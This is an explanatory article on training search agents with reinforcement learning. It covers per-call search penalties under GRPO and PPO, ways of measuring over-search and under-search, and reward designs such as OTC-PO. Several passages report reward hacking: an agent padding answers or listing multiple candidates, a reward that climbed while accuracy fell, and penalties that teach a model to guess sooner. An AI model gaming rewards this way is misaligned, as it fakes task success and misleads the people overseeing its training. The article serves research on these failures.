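# Search-call penalties and the balance between searching too much and too little

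## How search agents are trained, and what a search call costs

A search agent is a language model that alternates reasoning with calls to a search tool before it answers. Without the tool, a model has only its internal knowledge, which stops at the date of its training data and is sparse on obscure subjects. A model that lacks a fact often produces a plausible false one. An older remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, runs one search on the user's question and gives the model the results before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a system cannot refine its query based on what it retrieved. A search agent decides when to search, what to look for and when to stop. Early search agents relied heavily on hand-written prompts or on imitation of example transcripts. Researchers have since turned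 to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions many times and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely.

A model that makes these decisions can search too much, by looking up something it already knows or continuing after it has the answer, or too little, by skipping a search it needed and answering incorrectly. Some researchers try to reduce excess searching with reward terms that penalize search calls, but a badly designed penalty can make the model skip searches it needs. Most of the experiments use small models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, that answer short questions from a copy of Wikipedia. Larger models on the open web may behave differently.

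### One rollout, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the first step of reasoning to the final answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), whose training method is the starting point for most later work, includes an example rollout that takes two steps of research. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born.

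The model is prompted to reason each time it receives new information, to write a query between two markers when it lacks some knowledge, and to write its answer between two other markers. When it writes the closing query marker, software pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine, and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues generating.

In the printed example, a 7B model first searched for information on the fragrance and found a passage identifying the singer as Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found that it was McComb, Mississippi. It searched a third time for the location of McComb, read that the town is in Pike County, Mississippi, and gave the correct answer. Jin and colleagues describe the third search as self-verification. It was also redundant, because the first two searches had already found sufficient evidence.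 A comparison model that the team trained without a search tool mistook the singer for Beyoncé and answered Houston.

### The outcome reward

Search-R1 scores each training rollout with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The model gets no credit for well-phrased queries or for finding the right passage, and no penalty for searching. The rollout with three searches scored 1, and one that stopped after the second search would have scored the same. The model searched more often as training went on. *ReSearch* (2025), released in the same month, also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason with search, without example reasoning to imitate.

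Jin and colleagues trained on questions from two public collections, NQ and HotpotQA, and tested on seven collections that later papers use repeatedly. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly for two versions of the same 7B model, both trained by reinforcement learning, one without a search tool and one with it.

| Test set | Steps | Questions | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
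| NQ (Natural Questions) | one | Queries that real users typed into Google | 29.7 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | one | Trivia questions by quiz enthusiasts | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | one | Facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure | 20.2 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA | several | Questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles | 24.2 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | several | Template questions over linked Wikipedia facts | 27.3 | 38.2 |
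| MuSiQue | several | Chains of two to four single-step questions | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | several | A small handwritten set that Google could not answer directly | 29.6 | 43.2 |

The averages are 27.6 without search and 43.1 with it. Retrieval-augmented generation, with its single search, averaged 30.4 on the same seven sets.

In all of these systems, a rollout is a single string of tokens (words or pieces of words) containing both the model's own text and the retrieved passages that the software pasted in. Ordinary training would adjust the probability of every token, so it would push the model towards or away from producing Wikipedia's sentences itself. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text, so that the loss (the quantity that training minimises) counts only tokens the model generated. Their 7B model averaged 43.1 with the mask and 34.3 without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025),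 which replaces the search engine with a simulated one during training, repeated the comparison on a different 3B model and found a smaller gap, 36.1 against 34.5, with no difference on MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

### From scores to updates

Many search agents learn through an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. For each question the current model produces a group of rollouts, five in Search-R1's GRPO runs, and each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that mean:

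$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of the rollout. Training makes every token that the model wrote in a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clip on the change in each token's probability and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model keep each update small. Since all these tokens share one advantage, training reinforces a redundant query in a correct rollout as much as the query that found the answer.

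Suppose the model attempts a question four times and gets it right three times. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and the wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards the strength of the update equals the standard deviation. For $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$, that is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is 0.433 here and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two are right and two are wrong. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so the update is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

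Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm and the default in Search-R1, compares each rollout with a prediction from a second model, typically about as large as the first, instead of with a group of other attempts. Jin and colleagues tried both algorithms and found that neither did better on every model. GRPO learned faster, but its reward could collapse in long runs.

### What a call costs, and what a missing call costs

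*ZeroSearch* puts the fees for about 64,000 Google queries at $586.70, a little under one cent each. That is trivial for one user but considerable in training. Search-R1's PPO runs lasted 500 steps at a batch size of 512, or 256,000 rollouts, and one query per rollout would have cost about $2,350 at that price. Search-R1 avoided these fees by searching a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

A call also takes time, because the model cannot write while it waits for results. In the fragrance example, the searches had to run one after another because the query about Britney Spears depended on the passage that named her.

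Retrieved text takes up context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Search-R1 allows up to 500 tokens of retrieved content per search and at most 4,096 tokens per sequence, so three searches that each return the full 500 would fill more than a third of the space.

Retrieved text may also mislead the model. Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages that each search returned and got average scores of 37.5 with one passage, 43.1 with three and 40.0 with five. They hypothesize that the fourth and fifth passages were often irrelevant, and that a model that sees a lot of irrelevant text in training learns to rely less on what it retrieves. The experiment varied the passages per call but not the limit on calls, so it is only indirect evidence that an extra search can do harm.

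A model that doesn't search has to guess, but the guess may be right. Without a search tool, the model answered 53.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so a search was probably unnecessary for about half of that set. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the same model answered 20.2% correctly and search more than doubled the score, so no fixed number of searches suits both datasets.

### Why a small penalty can decide everything

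A natural response to these costs is a per-call penalty, a reward term that falls as the number of search calls in a rollout rises. The simplest version is $r_i = c_i - \lambda n_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n_i$ is the number of calls and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each call. Under GRPO, even a penalty of 0.01 may not be negligible beside a reward of 1, as the table shows for four rollouts with one, two, two and three calls. In the middle columns, all four answers are correct. In the last two, the one-call rollout's answer is wrong.

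| Rollout | Calls | Reward, all correct | Advantage | Reward, A wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | +1.41 | −0.01 | −1.73 |
| B | 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | +0.59 |
| C | 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | +0.59 |
| D | 3 | 0.97 | −1.41 | 0.97 | +0.56 |

When A is wrong, correctness swamps the penalty, and D's extra call costs it almost nothing. When all four are correct, the penalty supplies the only difference between the rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches that difference until A receives a stronger push than any correct rollout in the mixed group. The size of the charge drops out altogether. With every $c_i$ equal to 1, the distance of a reward from the mean is $-\lambda(n_i - \bar{n})$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of calls, and the standard deviation is $\lambda\,\text{std}(n)$. The two $\lambda$s cancel:

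$$A_i = -\frac{n_i - \bar{n}}{\text{std}(n)}$$

Penalties of 0.0001 and 0.5 would produce the same advantages. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show the same effect with groups of two rollouts and two rewards added together, where the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give the same advantages. PPO does not divide by the standard deviation within each question's group, so a small penalty stays small.

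Such groups are common on easy questions. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all four rollouts will be correct about 66% of the time, compared with about 6% for a question it gets right half the time. The penalty therefore acts most strongly where the model is already reliable, which is roughly where a designer would want fewer searches. It keeps favoring fewer searches as long as the rollouts stay correct and differ in their call counts. Once the rollouts with fewer searches begin to fail, the reward for correct answers works against it.

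*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies very small reward differences to order one, whether they reflect quality or noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in a normalised update, which grows as the rewards within a group draw closer together. The call count is exact, but rollout A may have reached its answer by a lucky guess, so one search may not have been enough. Without the division, $\lambda$ again determines how much each call counts, and A's advantage is 0.01. The evidence on whether removing it helps is mixed. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, doing so improved results on open-ended writing tasks, where a learned model supplied noisy rewards, but made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a tool-calling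 task with two rewards, the model learned one and failed to converge on the other.

The second reason concerns groups where all four answers are wrong. The same cancellation applies, so the rollout that searched least gets the largest advantage. Training then favours guessing sooner on questions the model cannot yet answer.

That would be reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a search agent rewarded for the share of reference words that appeared in its answer learned to pad its answers with irrelevant information. When the researchers penalised length, it listed several candidate answers within the limit. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues observe that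 when one of several rewards is much easier to earn than the rest, the model often maximises that one whatever weights the designers assign. A reward for fewer searches is among the easiest to earn, because the model only has to stop searching.

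## What counts as too much or too little searching

A search is redundant if the evidence already found is sufficient, as with the third search in the fragrance example. An unnecessary search looks for something the model could have answered from its own knowledge. If the model could have recalled that Curious is a Britney Spears perfume, its first search would have been unnecessary. Over-search includes both, along with any other search that does not improve the answer. Under-search is failing to search when the model needs outside information.

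*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives formal definitions that apply to one step at a time. A step is the part of a rollout in which the model answers one sub-question, with or without a search. Let $M$ be the model's internal knowledge, $a_t$ the sub-answer it reaches in step $t$, and $a_t^*$ the true sub-answer.

- Step $t$ is over-search if the model searched but could have derived $a_t$ from $M$ and the earlier steps alone.
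- Step $t$ is under-search if the model did not search and $a_t \neq a_t^*$.

The definition of over-search includes $M$, which covers unnecessary searches, and the earlier steps with any passages already retrieved, which cover redundant ones. It depends on a counterfactual, which is what the model would have concluded without the new results. The definition of under-search involves no counterfactual and counts any error in a step without a search, even if the search engine had nothing on the subject or the model had the right facts and combined them badly. A stricter definition would count only the errors that a search would have prevented.

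A single rollout can contain both too much and too little searching. On a question that depends on two linked facts, the model may look up the one it already knows and guess the other.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching across a whole dataset, as a system's costs continuing to grow while its share of correct responses barely changes. The paper does not judge single searches because a model may reach the right answer for the wrong reason, or switch between right and wrong answers as more results come in. The definition also covers searches on questions that have no answer, such as who will be president of the United States in 2075.

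### The same search for different models

Whether a search is wasteful depends on the model as well as the question. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, assume that each model needs some minimum number of calls to answer a given question correctly. The minimum is zero if the model can answer from memory. Nobody knows it in advance, so researchers have to estimate it from samples.

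In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, the open model family used in most of this research, without a search tool. On TriviaQA, the 3B model answered 44.9% of questions correctly and the 7B model 55.7%. So on at least 10.8% of the questions, the 3B model needed a search that the 7B model did not. The gap was similar on Bamboogle (28.8% against 40.0%) but small on PopQA (14.4% against 16.9%), where both models needed outside help with most questions.

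A model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can and cannot reliably answer from internal knowledge, also moves during training. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions their model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A search the model needed at step 100 could be unnecessary 200 steps later, so if researchers label which questions need a search before training, those labels go out of date.

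### Replaying a search from memory

The most direct way to find avoidable searches is to remove a search and see whether the model reaches the same answer. In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues did this with two 7B search agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on the four multi-step test sets. Another model, QwQ-32B, first split each rollout into steps. The researchers then cut the rollout just before each query, keeping the reasoning that led up to it, and added a first-person sentence saying the agent would answer from its own knowledge. The agent continued from there without searching. QwQ-32B compared the new answer with the one the agent had reached after searching, and the search counted as avoidable if the two were equivalent.

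By this test, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's search steps and 27.7% of Search-R1's were avoidable. Avoidable searches appeared both in rollouts with few searches and in rollouts with many.

Wu and colleagues describe these as steps that the agent could have answered correctly without searching, but the procedure only checks whether the agent's answers with and without searching agree. If the agent recalls the wrong director for a film and a misleading passage leads it to the same wrong name, the step counts as over-search, although the agent needed better information. If the agent remembers the right name and the passage misleads it, the answers differ and the search counts as useful, although it did harm.

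Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, call this replay brittle. The added sentence can conflict with the reasoning before it and produce unnatural answers, and regenerating text at the end of a long rollout is expensive. They give the agent only the search query, as a question on its own, and have an outside model compare its answer with the conclusion the agent drew after searching. The over-search rate is then

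$$\text{over-search rate} = \frac{\text{search steps whose answer the agent can reproduce from memory}}{\text{all search steps}}$$

This is faster, but it discards the earlier steps. If the agent retrieves a passage that states a singer's birthplace and then searches for the birthplace again, the second search counts as necessary unless the agent also knows the birthplace from memory. The rate therefore counts searches for facts the agent already knows from memory, but misses many searches for facts it has already retrieved.

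Tang and colleagues take the same approach with their step-level over-search ratio, the share of search queries for which the model's own answer agrees with what the search returned. They describe it as a measure of redundant search, but it too depends on what the model knows without searching, not on whether the evidence already gathered was sufficient.

Small differences in procedure seem to change the measured over-search rate a great deal. *HiPRAG* reports a rate of 2.3% for its method, while Tang and colleagues measured 19.5% for a 7B HiPRAG agent. The two teams used different prompts and judges, and may have tested different training runs, so a rate from one paper is not a safe baseline for another.

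### Errors in steps without a search

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues measured under-search by checking the steps in which the agent relied on reasoning alone. They gave each sub-question to GPT-4o, a stronger model, and used its answer as the reference. QwQ-32B then judged whether the agent's answer matched. R1-Searcher's answers failed to match in 63% of these steps and Search-R1's in 33.98%. R1-Searcher's error rate was highest, above 72%, when it made no searches. Search-R1's was 48.70% in rollouts with four searches, which the researchers tentatively attribute to harder decisions late in a rollout.

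These error rates are at best an upper limit on under-search, because many errors aren't caused by missing information. For example, an agent may retrieve the release dates of two films and still name the wrong one as the earlier. The rates include this mistake because reasoning over earlier search results is a step without a search. GPT-4o can also be wrong, in which case a correct answer from the agent counts as an error.

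In *HiPRAG*, Wu and colleagues use an outside model to check the facts and logic of each step the agent takes without searching, so their under-search rate also includes errors of logic. They do not count steps that are correct but incomplete. Whether a partial answer is good enough depends on the agent's plan for the whole question, and penalizing such steps would push the agent to search more.

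A better test would repeat each failed step with a search and count only the steps that then succeed. Tang and colleagues do something similar for whole questions, classifying a question as needing search if four attempts without the tool all fail and at least one of four attempts with it succeeds.

The over-search and under-search rates also have different denominators, so they can't be added or traded off against each other. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, searches in 95 of them, and gets three of the other five wrong. Its under-search rate is 60%, even though it under-searched in only three of its 100 steps.

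### Counting searches for a whole question

Counting an agent's searches and comparing the total with what the question requires takes less computation. Bamboogle and MuSiQue list how many facts each question combines, and *Search Wisely* compares this with the number of searches. The table gives the results on MuSiQue, with accuracy calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect answers.

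| Searches compared with facts required | R1-Searcher: share of questions | R1-Searcher: accuracy | Search-R1: share of questions | Search-R1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 21.8% | 13% | 8.8% | 20% |
| Equal | 67.6% | 32% | 40.0% | 31% |
| More | 10.6% | 17% | 51.2% | 17% |

Search-R1 searched more times than the question had facts on half of MuSiQue and 40.8% of Bamboogle. R1-Searcher did so on only 10.6% of MuSiQue and 6.4% of Bamboogle. Both agents started from the same 7B model, so the training method matters as well as model size.

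An agent struggling with a hard question will probably try more queries, so the low accuracy in the bottom row does not prove that extra searches cause wrong answers. The number of facts depends only on the question, but an agent that already knows one of them needs fewer searches, and one whose first query returned nothing useful has good reason to try again.

Tang and colleagues take the model's knowledge into account with a question-level over-search ratio. They collect the questions that the model can answer correctly without searching, $D_{\text{para}}$, and compute

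$$\text{question-level ratio} = \frac{\text{questions in } D_{\text{para}} \text{ on which the agent searched at least once}}{\text{questions in } D_{\text{para}}}$$

The ratio ignores how often the agent searched, so one call counts the same as five. It also excludes questions outside $D_{\text{para}}$, and an agent that never searches gets a perfect score of zero. Because each model has its own $D_{\text{para}}$, two models' ratios are computed over different sets of questions.

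The question-level and step-level ratios can differ widely for the same agent. A 7B model that Tang and colleagues trained with an outcome reward searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory, but its step-level ratio averaged 15.4%. On TriviaQA, where the untrained model answers more than half of the questions unaided, the step-level ratio was only 30.1%. The agent made 2.26 searches per question there, and some may have been for side details that it did not know and did not need.

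Xie and colleagues estimate the minimal number of searches by truncation. For each correct response, they make the model answer again with only its first $t$ searches, for every $t$ down to zero, and take the smallest $t$ that still gives a correct response. Six models, including some as large as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, made 0.620 searches per question on average when 0.364 would have been enough. Xie and colleagues report this as 70.5% over-search. Equivalently, about 41% of the searches were surplus, or roughly one for every four correct responses.

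Truncation detects both unnecessary and redundant searches, and it tests correctness directly. But it requires many extra runs and leaves out searches on questions the model got wrong. It also makes two searches look wasted when a model guesses right after one search and then uses two more to confirm the guess.

### Correct answers per unit of cost

Some measures combine accuracy and cost in one number. Wang and colleagues define tool productivity as

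$$\text{tool productivity} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of tool calls}}$$

Productivity, the number of correct answers per search call, rises whenever calls fall by a larger percentage than correct answers do. Wang and colleagues trained a 3B model with PPO to answer NQ questions, once with Search-R1's outcome reward and once with a reward that favors fewer calls. Per 1,000 questions, the model trained with Search-R1's reward gave 403 correct answers with 1,738 calls, and the other gave 355 with 1,010. Productivity rose 51%, from 0.232 to 0.351, while accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points. The second model made 728 fewer calls and gave 48 fewer correct answers, which is about 15 calls saved for each correct answer lost. At the Google price of a little under a cent per query, that saves about 14 cents per lost answer, a trade few users would accept.

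Tool productivity also has to be read alongside accuracy, because the ratio goes to infinity as calls approach zero. In Wang and colleagues' results, a 7B model without a search tool answers 27.0% of NQ correctly. If it made one useless search for every ten questions, its productivity would be 2.7, about six times that of the best search agent in the same comparison, which answers 44.4% correctly.

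Xie and colleagues' measure, Tokens Per Correctness, counts more kinds of cost:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + \lambda x_q + \mu |S_q|\right)}{\sum_q \text{Correct}(q)}$$

A lower value is better. For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model generates, $x_q$ is the number of input tokens, including everything it retrieves, and $|S_q|$ is the number of searches. $\text{Correct}(q)$ is 1 if the model answers correctly or declines to answer a question that has no answer. The coefficients $\lambda$ and $\mu$ convert input tokens and searches into output tokens. Xie and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\mu = 500$, so four input tokens count as one output token and one search counts as 500.

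The value of $\lambda$ follows from the cited prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, but $\mu = 500$ is too low for the cited search price of $5 per 1,000 queries. At these prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, so Tokens Per Correctness as published understates the cost of searching. For example, a response that generates 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and makes two searches totals 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700 units with $\mu = 500$, and searches account for 59% of the total. With $\mu = 8{,}300$, the total is 17,300 units, and searches account for 96%.

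The measure is also hard to interpret when searching helps only a little. Xie and colleagues varied how many search turns OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini could use on 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Accuracy in the table is the average over answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Maximum search turns | Accuracy | Tokens Per Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 721.9 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,526.6 |
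| 3 | 60.85% | 4,660.6 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,509.8 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120.4 |

After three turns, cost almost doubled while accuracy slipped, which is over-search on any reasonable definition. However, the setting without search has the lowest Tokens Per Correctness and also the lowest accuracy. Xie and colleagues state that over-searching can occur even while accuracy rises, if cost grows faster. By that rule the first search turn is already over-search, since it multiplied the cost by almost five and raised accuracy by 2.45 points. Yet they describe its return as exceptional, because there they calculate the gain in accuracy per thousand extra tokens. That gain was 0.874 points for the first turn and close to zero or negative for most later ones. The later values are mostly noise, because 0.1 points of accuracy is about one question.

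Tokens Per Correctness also depends on how much a model writes. Without search, o4-mini scores 721.9 and GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length, scores 176.0. Xie and colleagues therefore use the measure mainly to compare one model with and without search.

### How over-search grows under an outcome reward

Search-R1 made more search calls as training progressed, but this is not necessarily over-search, since the model also answered more questions correctly. Tang and colleagues separated the two in an agent trained from scratch with an outcome reward. The share of rollouts without any search fell to nearly zero by step 50, while the share of searches made after the agent already had sufficient evidence kept rising and approached 50%. The second share measures redundant search in the strict sense, so it is not comparable with the step-level ratio of about 15%, which depends on the model's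 memory.

By the end of training, all three kinds of agent (Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B, and Qwen3 at 4B) searched on every question they could have answered from memory, on all seven test sets. They averaged between 2.21 and 2.94 searches per question.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to a reward that encourages search on hard questions but doesn't reflect whether a search was necessary. Under GRPO, the habit could spread to easy questions. When the model can't answer a question from memory, rollouts that search succeed more often, so training reinforces searching. When it can, rollouts with and without a search tend to succeed about equally often, so the reward doesn't push the agent back towards answering directly.

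Wang and colleagues found signs that larger models over-search more. When they reproduced Search-R1 with PPO, the 7B agent made 3.28 calls per question on NQ and the 3B agent made 1.74, even though NQ questions require a single fact and the larger model already knows more of those facts. Most of the 7B agent's calls added almost nothing to accuracy. After training with a reward for fewer calls, it scored 44.6% with 1.04 calls per question, compared with 44.9% before. Wang and colleagues call this pattern cognitive offloading. They argue that a model that can always search has little incentive to develop its own reasoning, and that the problem worsens as models grow.

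The evidence that larger models are more prone to over-search is thin. With GRPO in place of PPO, the gap on NQ shrank to 1.70 searches against 1.43. Tang and colleagues' own outcome-trained agents also searched more at 7B than at 3B (2.94 against 2.26 on average over the seven sets). But when the same team tested Search-R1 agents built on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, the 7B agent searched slightly less than the 3B one (1.25 against 1.47). All of these comparisons involve two sizes of one model family. There is much stronger evidence that an outcome reward allows over-search to grow.

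### Guesses, outdated facts and confirming searches

Some searches are hard to classify even with full information about the rollout.

An agent may skip a search, guess, and happen to be right. The formal definition in *Search Wisely* does not count this as under-search, because the sub-answer is correct. The knowledge-boundary standard does, because the model could not reliably answer the question. Lucky guesses also affect replay, where a search the agent needed looks avoidable if the agent guesses right when that search is removed.

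Repeated sampling only partly filters out lucky guesses. Tang and colleagues treat a question as answerable without search if the model answers it correctly in at least two of four attempts without the tool. If the model has a 10% chance of guessing right each time, the question passes this test about 5% of the time. But some HotpotQA questions ask the model to compare two things, and if a blind guess is right half the time, the question passes 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a single attempt. Requiring four correct answers out of four would lower this to 6%, but a question that the model answers correctly on 80% of its attempts would then fail 59% of the time. Tang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to four in training, and two gave the best accuracy.

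Outdated knowledge raises a different problem. Suppose a model learned in 2024 who manages a football club, and the club has since hired someone else. The model will confidently give the old name on every attempt, so repeated sampling doesn't expose the error. Whether a search counts as necessary then depends on what it is judged against. A replay against a current search engine would correctly mark the search as necessary, because the two answers differ. If GPT-4o judges a step without a search, it might approve the old name because it learned the same one. A test set compiled while the former manager was in post would place the question in $D_{\text{para}}$ and count the search as waste.

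The usual experiments don't cover this case. They search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which is older than the models, so a search may replace a current fact with an outdated one. Xie and colleagues compared a 2018 copy with one from 2025 on six models. Average accuracy on answerable questions was almost the same (71.1% against 71.4%), which suggests that few of their questions depended on recent changes. But Tokens Per Correctness was 23% higher with the old copy.

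Finally, an agent may search to check something it already believes. If the search confirms the belief, the answer doesn't change, and every measure based on replay counts the call as over-search. But the agent has to decide whether to search before it sees the result. Suppose an agent's memory is right on 70% of some class of questions, the agent can't tell which ones, and a search always returns the truth. If it searches every time, its accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, but replay classifies at least 70% of its searches as avoidable. The agent could skip those searches without losing accuracy only if it knew which of its beliefs were correct.

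A fairer standard would judge the decision by what the agent could have known at the time. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is right without a search, $s$ the probability that it is right after one, and $\lambda$ here the cost of a call as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. A search is worthwhile if

$$s - p > \lambda$$

With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the model should search whenever it is less than 95% sure. This also explains why Xie and colleagues regard any universal threshold as impractical. In casual conversation a mistake does little harm, so $\lambda$ is relatively high and the model should stop early. In medical diagnosis a mistake can do serious harm, so another search can be justified even if it only slightly lowers the chance of error. Legal research requires exhaustive coverage, so the idea of over-search is much less meaningful there.

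A search for a citation is easier to judge, provided a good answer is defined as including its source. A model may know a court's ruling and still need to look it up if the user wants a link to the judgment. That search improves the answer, so it is not over-search. On test sets such as NQ and HotpotQA, a few words count as a complete answer and a source earns no credit, so an agent trained on them is not rewarded for that search.

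## Charging for each call, or paying for it

The simplest per-call penalty, $r = c - \lambda n$, takes λ off the correctness score $c$ for each of a rollout's $n$ calls. If $p(n)$ is the model's chance of being right after $n$ calls, the expected reward is

$$E[r] = p(n) - \lambda n$$

One more call changes this by $p(n+1) - p(n) - \lambda$. A model that maximises the expected reward therefore makes the call only if

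$$p(n+1) - p(n) > \lambda$$

This is the earlier test $s - p > \lambda$, applied to every call in turn.

The rule considers only the next call, which is enough only if each search adds less than the one before it. Questions that chain two facts often don't meet that condition. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.10 with no search, 0.15 with one and 0.60 with two, and the penalty per call is λ = 0.12. One search lowers the expected reward from 0.10 to 0.03, while two searches raise it to 0.36. A model that rarely tries a second search will mostly get a lower reward when it searches, so it can learn not to search even though two searches would raise its reward.

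### A charge that multiplies the reward

Wang and colleagues scale the reward down instead of subtracting from it. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO), trains on

$$r = \alpha \cdot r_{\text{tool}} \cdot r_\phi$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the ordinary reward for a correct answer, $\alpha$ is a constant that they set to 1, and $r_{\text{tool}}$ shrinks as the number of calls grows. The PPO version, OTC-PPO, uses

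$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of calls in the rollout and $c$ now stands for a constant that sets how fast the reward decays. Wang and colleagues set it to the maximum number of calls, which is 4 in their search experiments. The factor is then 1 for no calls, 0.866 for one, 0.707 for two, 0.588 for three and 0.5 for four. A correct answer with four searches earns half as much as a correct answer with none, and a wrong answer earns nothing either way.

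In an invented example comparing the two designs, one search raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.9 on an easy question and from 0.1 to 0.2 on a hard one. The additive penalty is λ = 0.12.

| Expected reward | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, no search | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Additive, one search | 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| OTC-PPO, no search | 0.80 | 0.10 |
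| OTC-PPO, one search | 0.90 × 0.866 = 0.78 | 0.20 × 0.866 = 0.17 |

Under the additive reward, searching lowers the expected reward on both questions, because the gain is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.12. Under OTC-PPO, the model loses 0.134 for the search only when its answer is right. That happens 90% of the time on the easy question, so the average penalty is 0.121, which is more than the gain. On the hard question it happens 20% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.027, which is less than the gain.

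Under the multiplicative rule, a first search is therefore worthwhile only if $p(1)/p(0) > 1/0.866$, so it must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 15% of its current value. The required increase is 22% for the second search, 20% for the third and 18% for the fourth.

The better rule depends on what the charge is for. If it stands for a real cost, such as a fee, the additive form is the accurate one, since the fee is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. OTC-PPO's multiplicative form would favour a search that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.02, which gives only one more correct answer per hundred searches. But a model early in training is bad at searching, so its searches add little on most questions. An additive charge can stop it from searching before it learns to search well, while the multiplicative form reduces its reward very little.

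Wang and colleagues say their design preserves accuracy, and they support this with a proof taken from work on shortening a model's reasoning. The proof concerns an ideal model whose accuracy is 1, so it does not cover the easy question above, where a model earns more reward by skipping the search even though its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

### The correctness gate and its leaks

A correctness gate applies the search penalty only to rollouts whose answer is correct. Multiplying by $r_\phi$ is one way to build this gate. Tang and colleagues instead start with the answer's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and subtract 0.05 per penalized call only if the score is exactly 1. If answers are either right or wrong and every call is penalized, the gated reward is $c(1 - \lambda n)$, where $c$ again marks correctness. With λ = 0.12, the expected reward for one search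 is 0.792 on the easy question and 0.176 on the hard one, so the model searches only on the hard question, as it does under OTC-PPO.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the gate makes all the rewards zero, so GRPO does not favour the rollout that searched least. GRPO still favours that rollout when every answer is right. For four correct rollouts with one, two, two and three calls, the GRPO version of Wang and colleagues' reward (formula below) gives advantages of +1.35, +0.06, +0.06 and −1.47, close to the +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 of an ungated penalty.

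A gate can still let wrong answers earn reward. Many training rewards include a small bonus for putting the answer in the required format. Wang and colleagues consider the case where $r_\phi$ is the sum of correctness and format, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns the bonus multiplied by $r_{\text{tool}}$. Under the PPO formula, fewer calls then bring a higher reward even when the answer is wrong. They call this reasonable, since a wrong answer after fewer calls is better than one after more. But if every rollout in a GRPO group is wrong and well formatted, their rewards differ only because the call count scales the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation brings back the push towards guessing. The bonus also changes the marginal rule. On the hard question above, a format bonus larger than about 0.55 would mean that a search lowers the expected reward.

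Partial credit creates a smaller loophole in Tang and colleagues' reward, which penalizes searches only when the answer is perfect. If the reference answer is "Britney Spears", the answer "singer Britney Spears" has an F1 score of 0.8 and avoids the penalty, while an exact answer after five penalized searches receives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Few rollouts will involve five penalized searches, but an imperfect answer can receive a higher reward than a perfect one.

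### The penalty for too few calls

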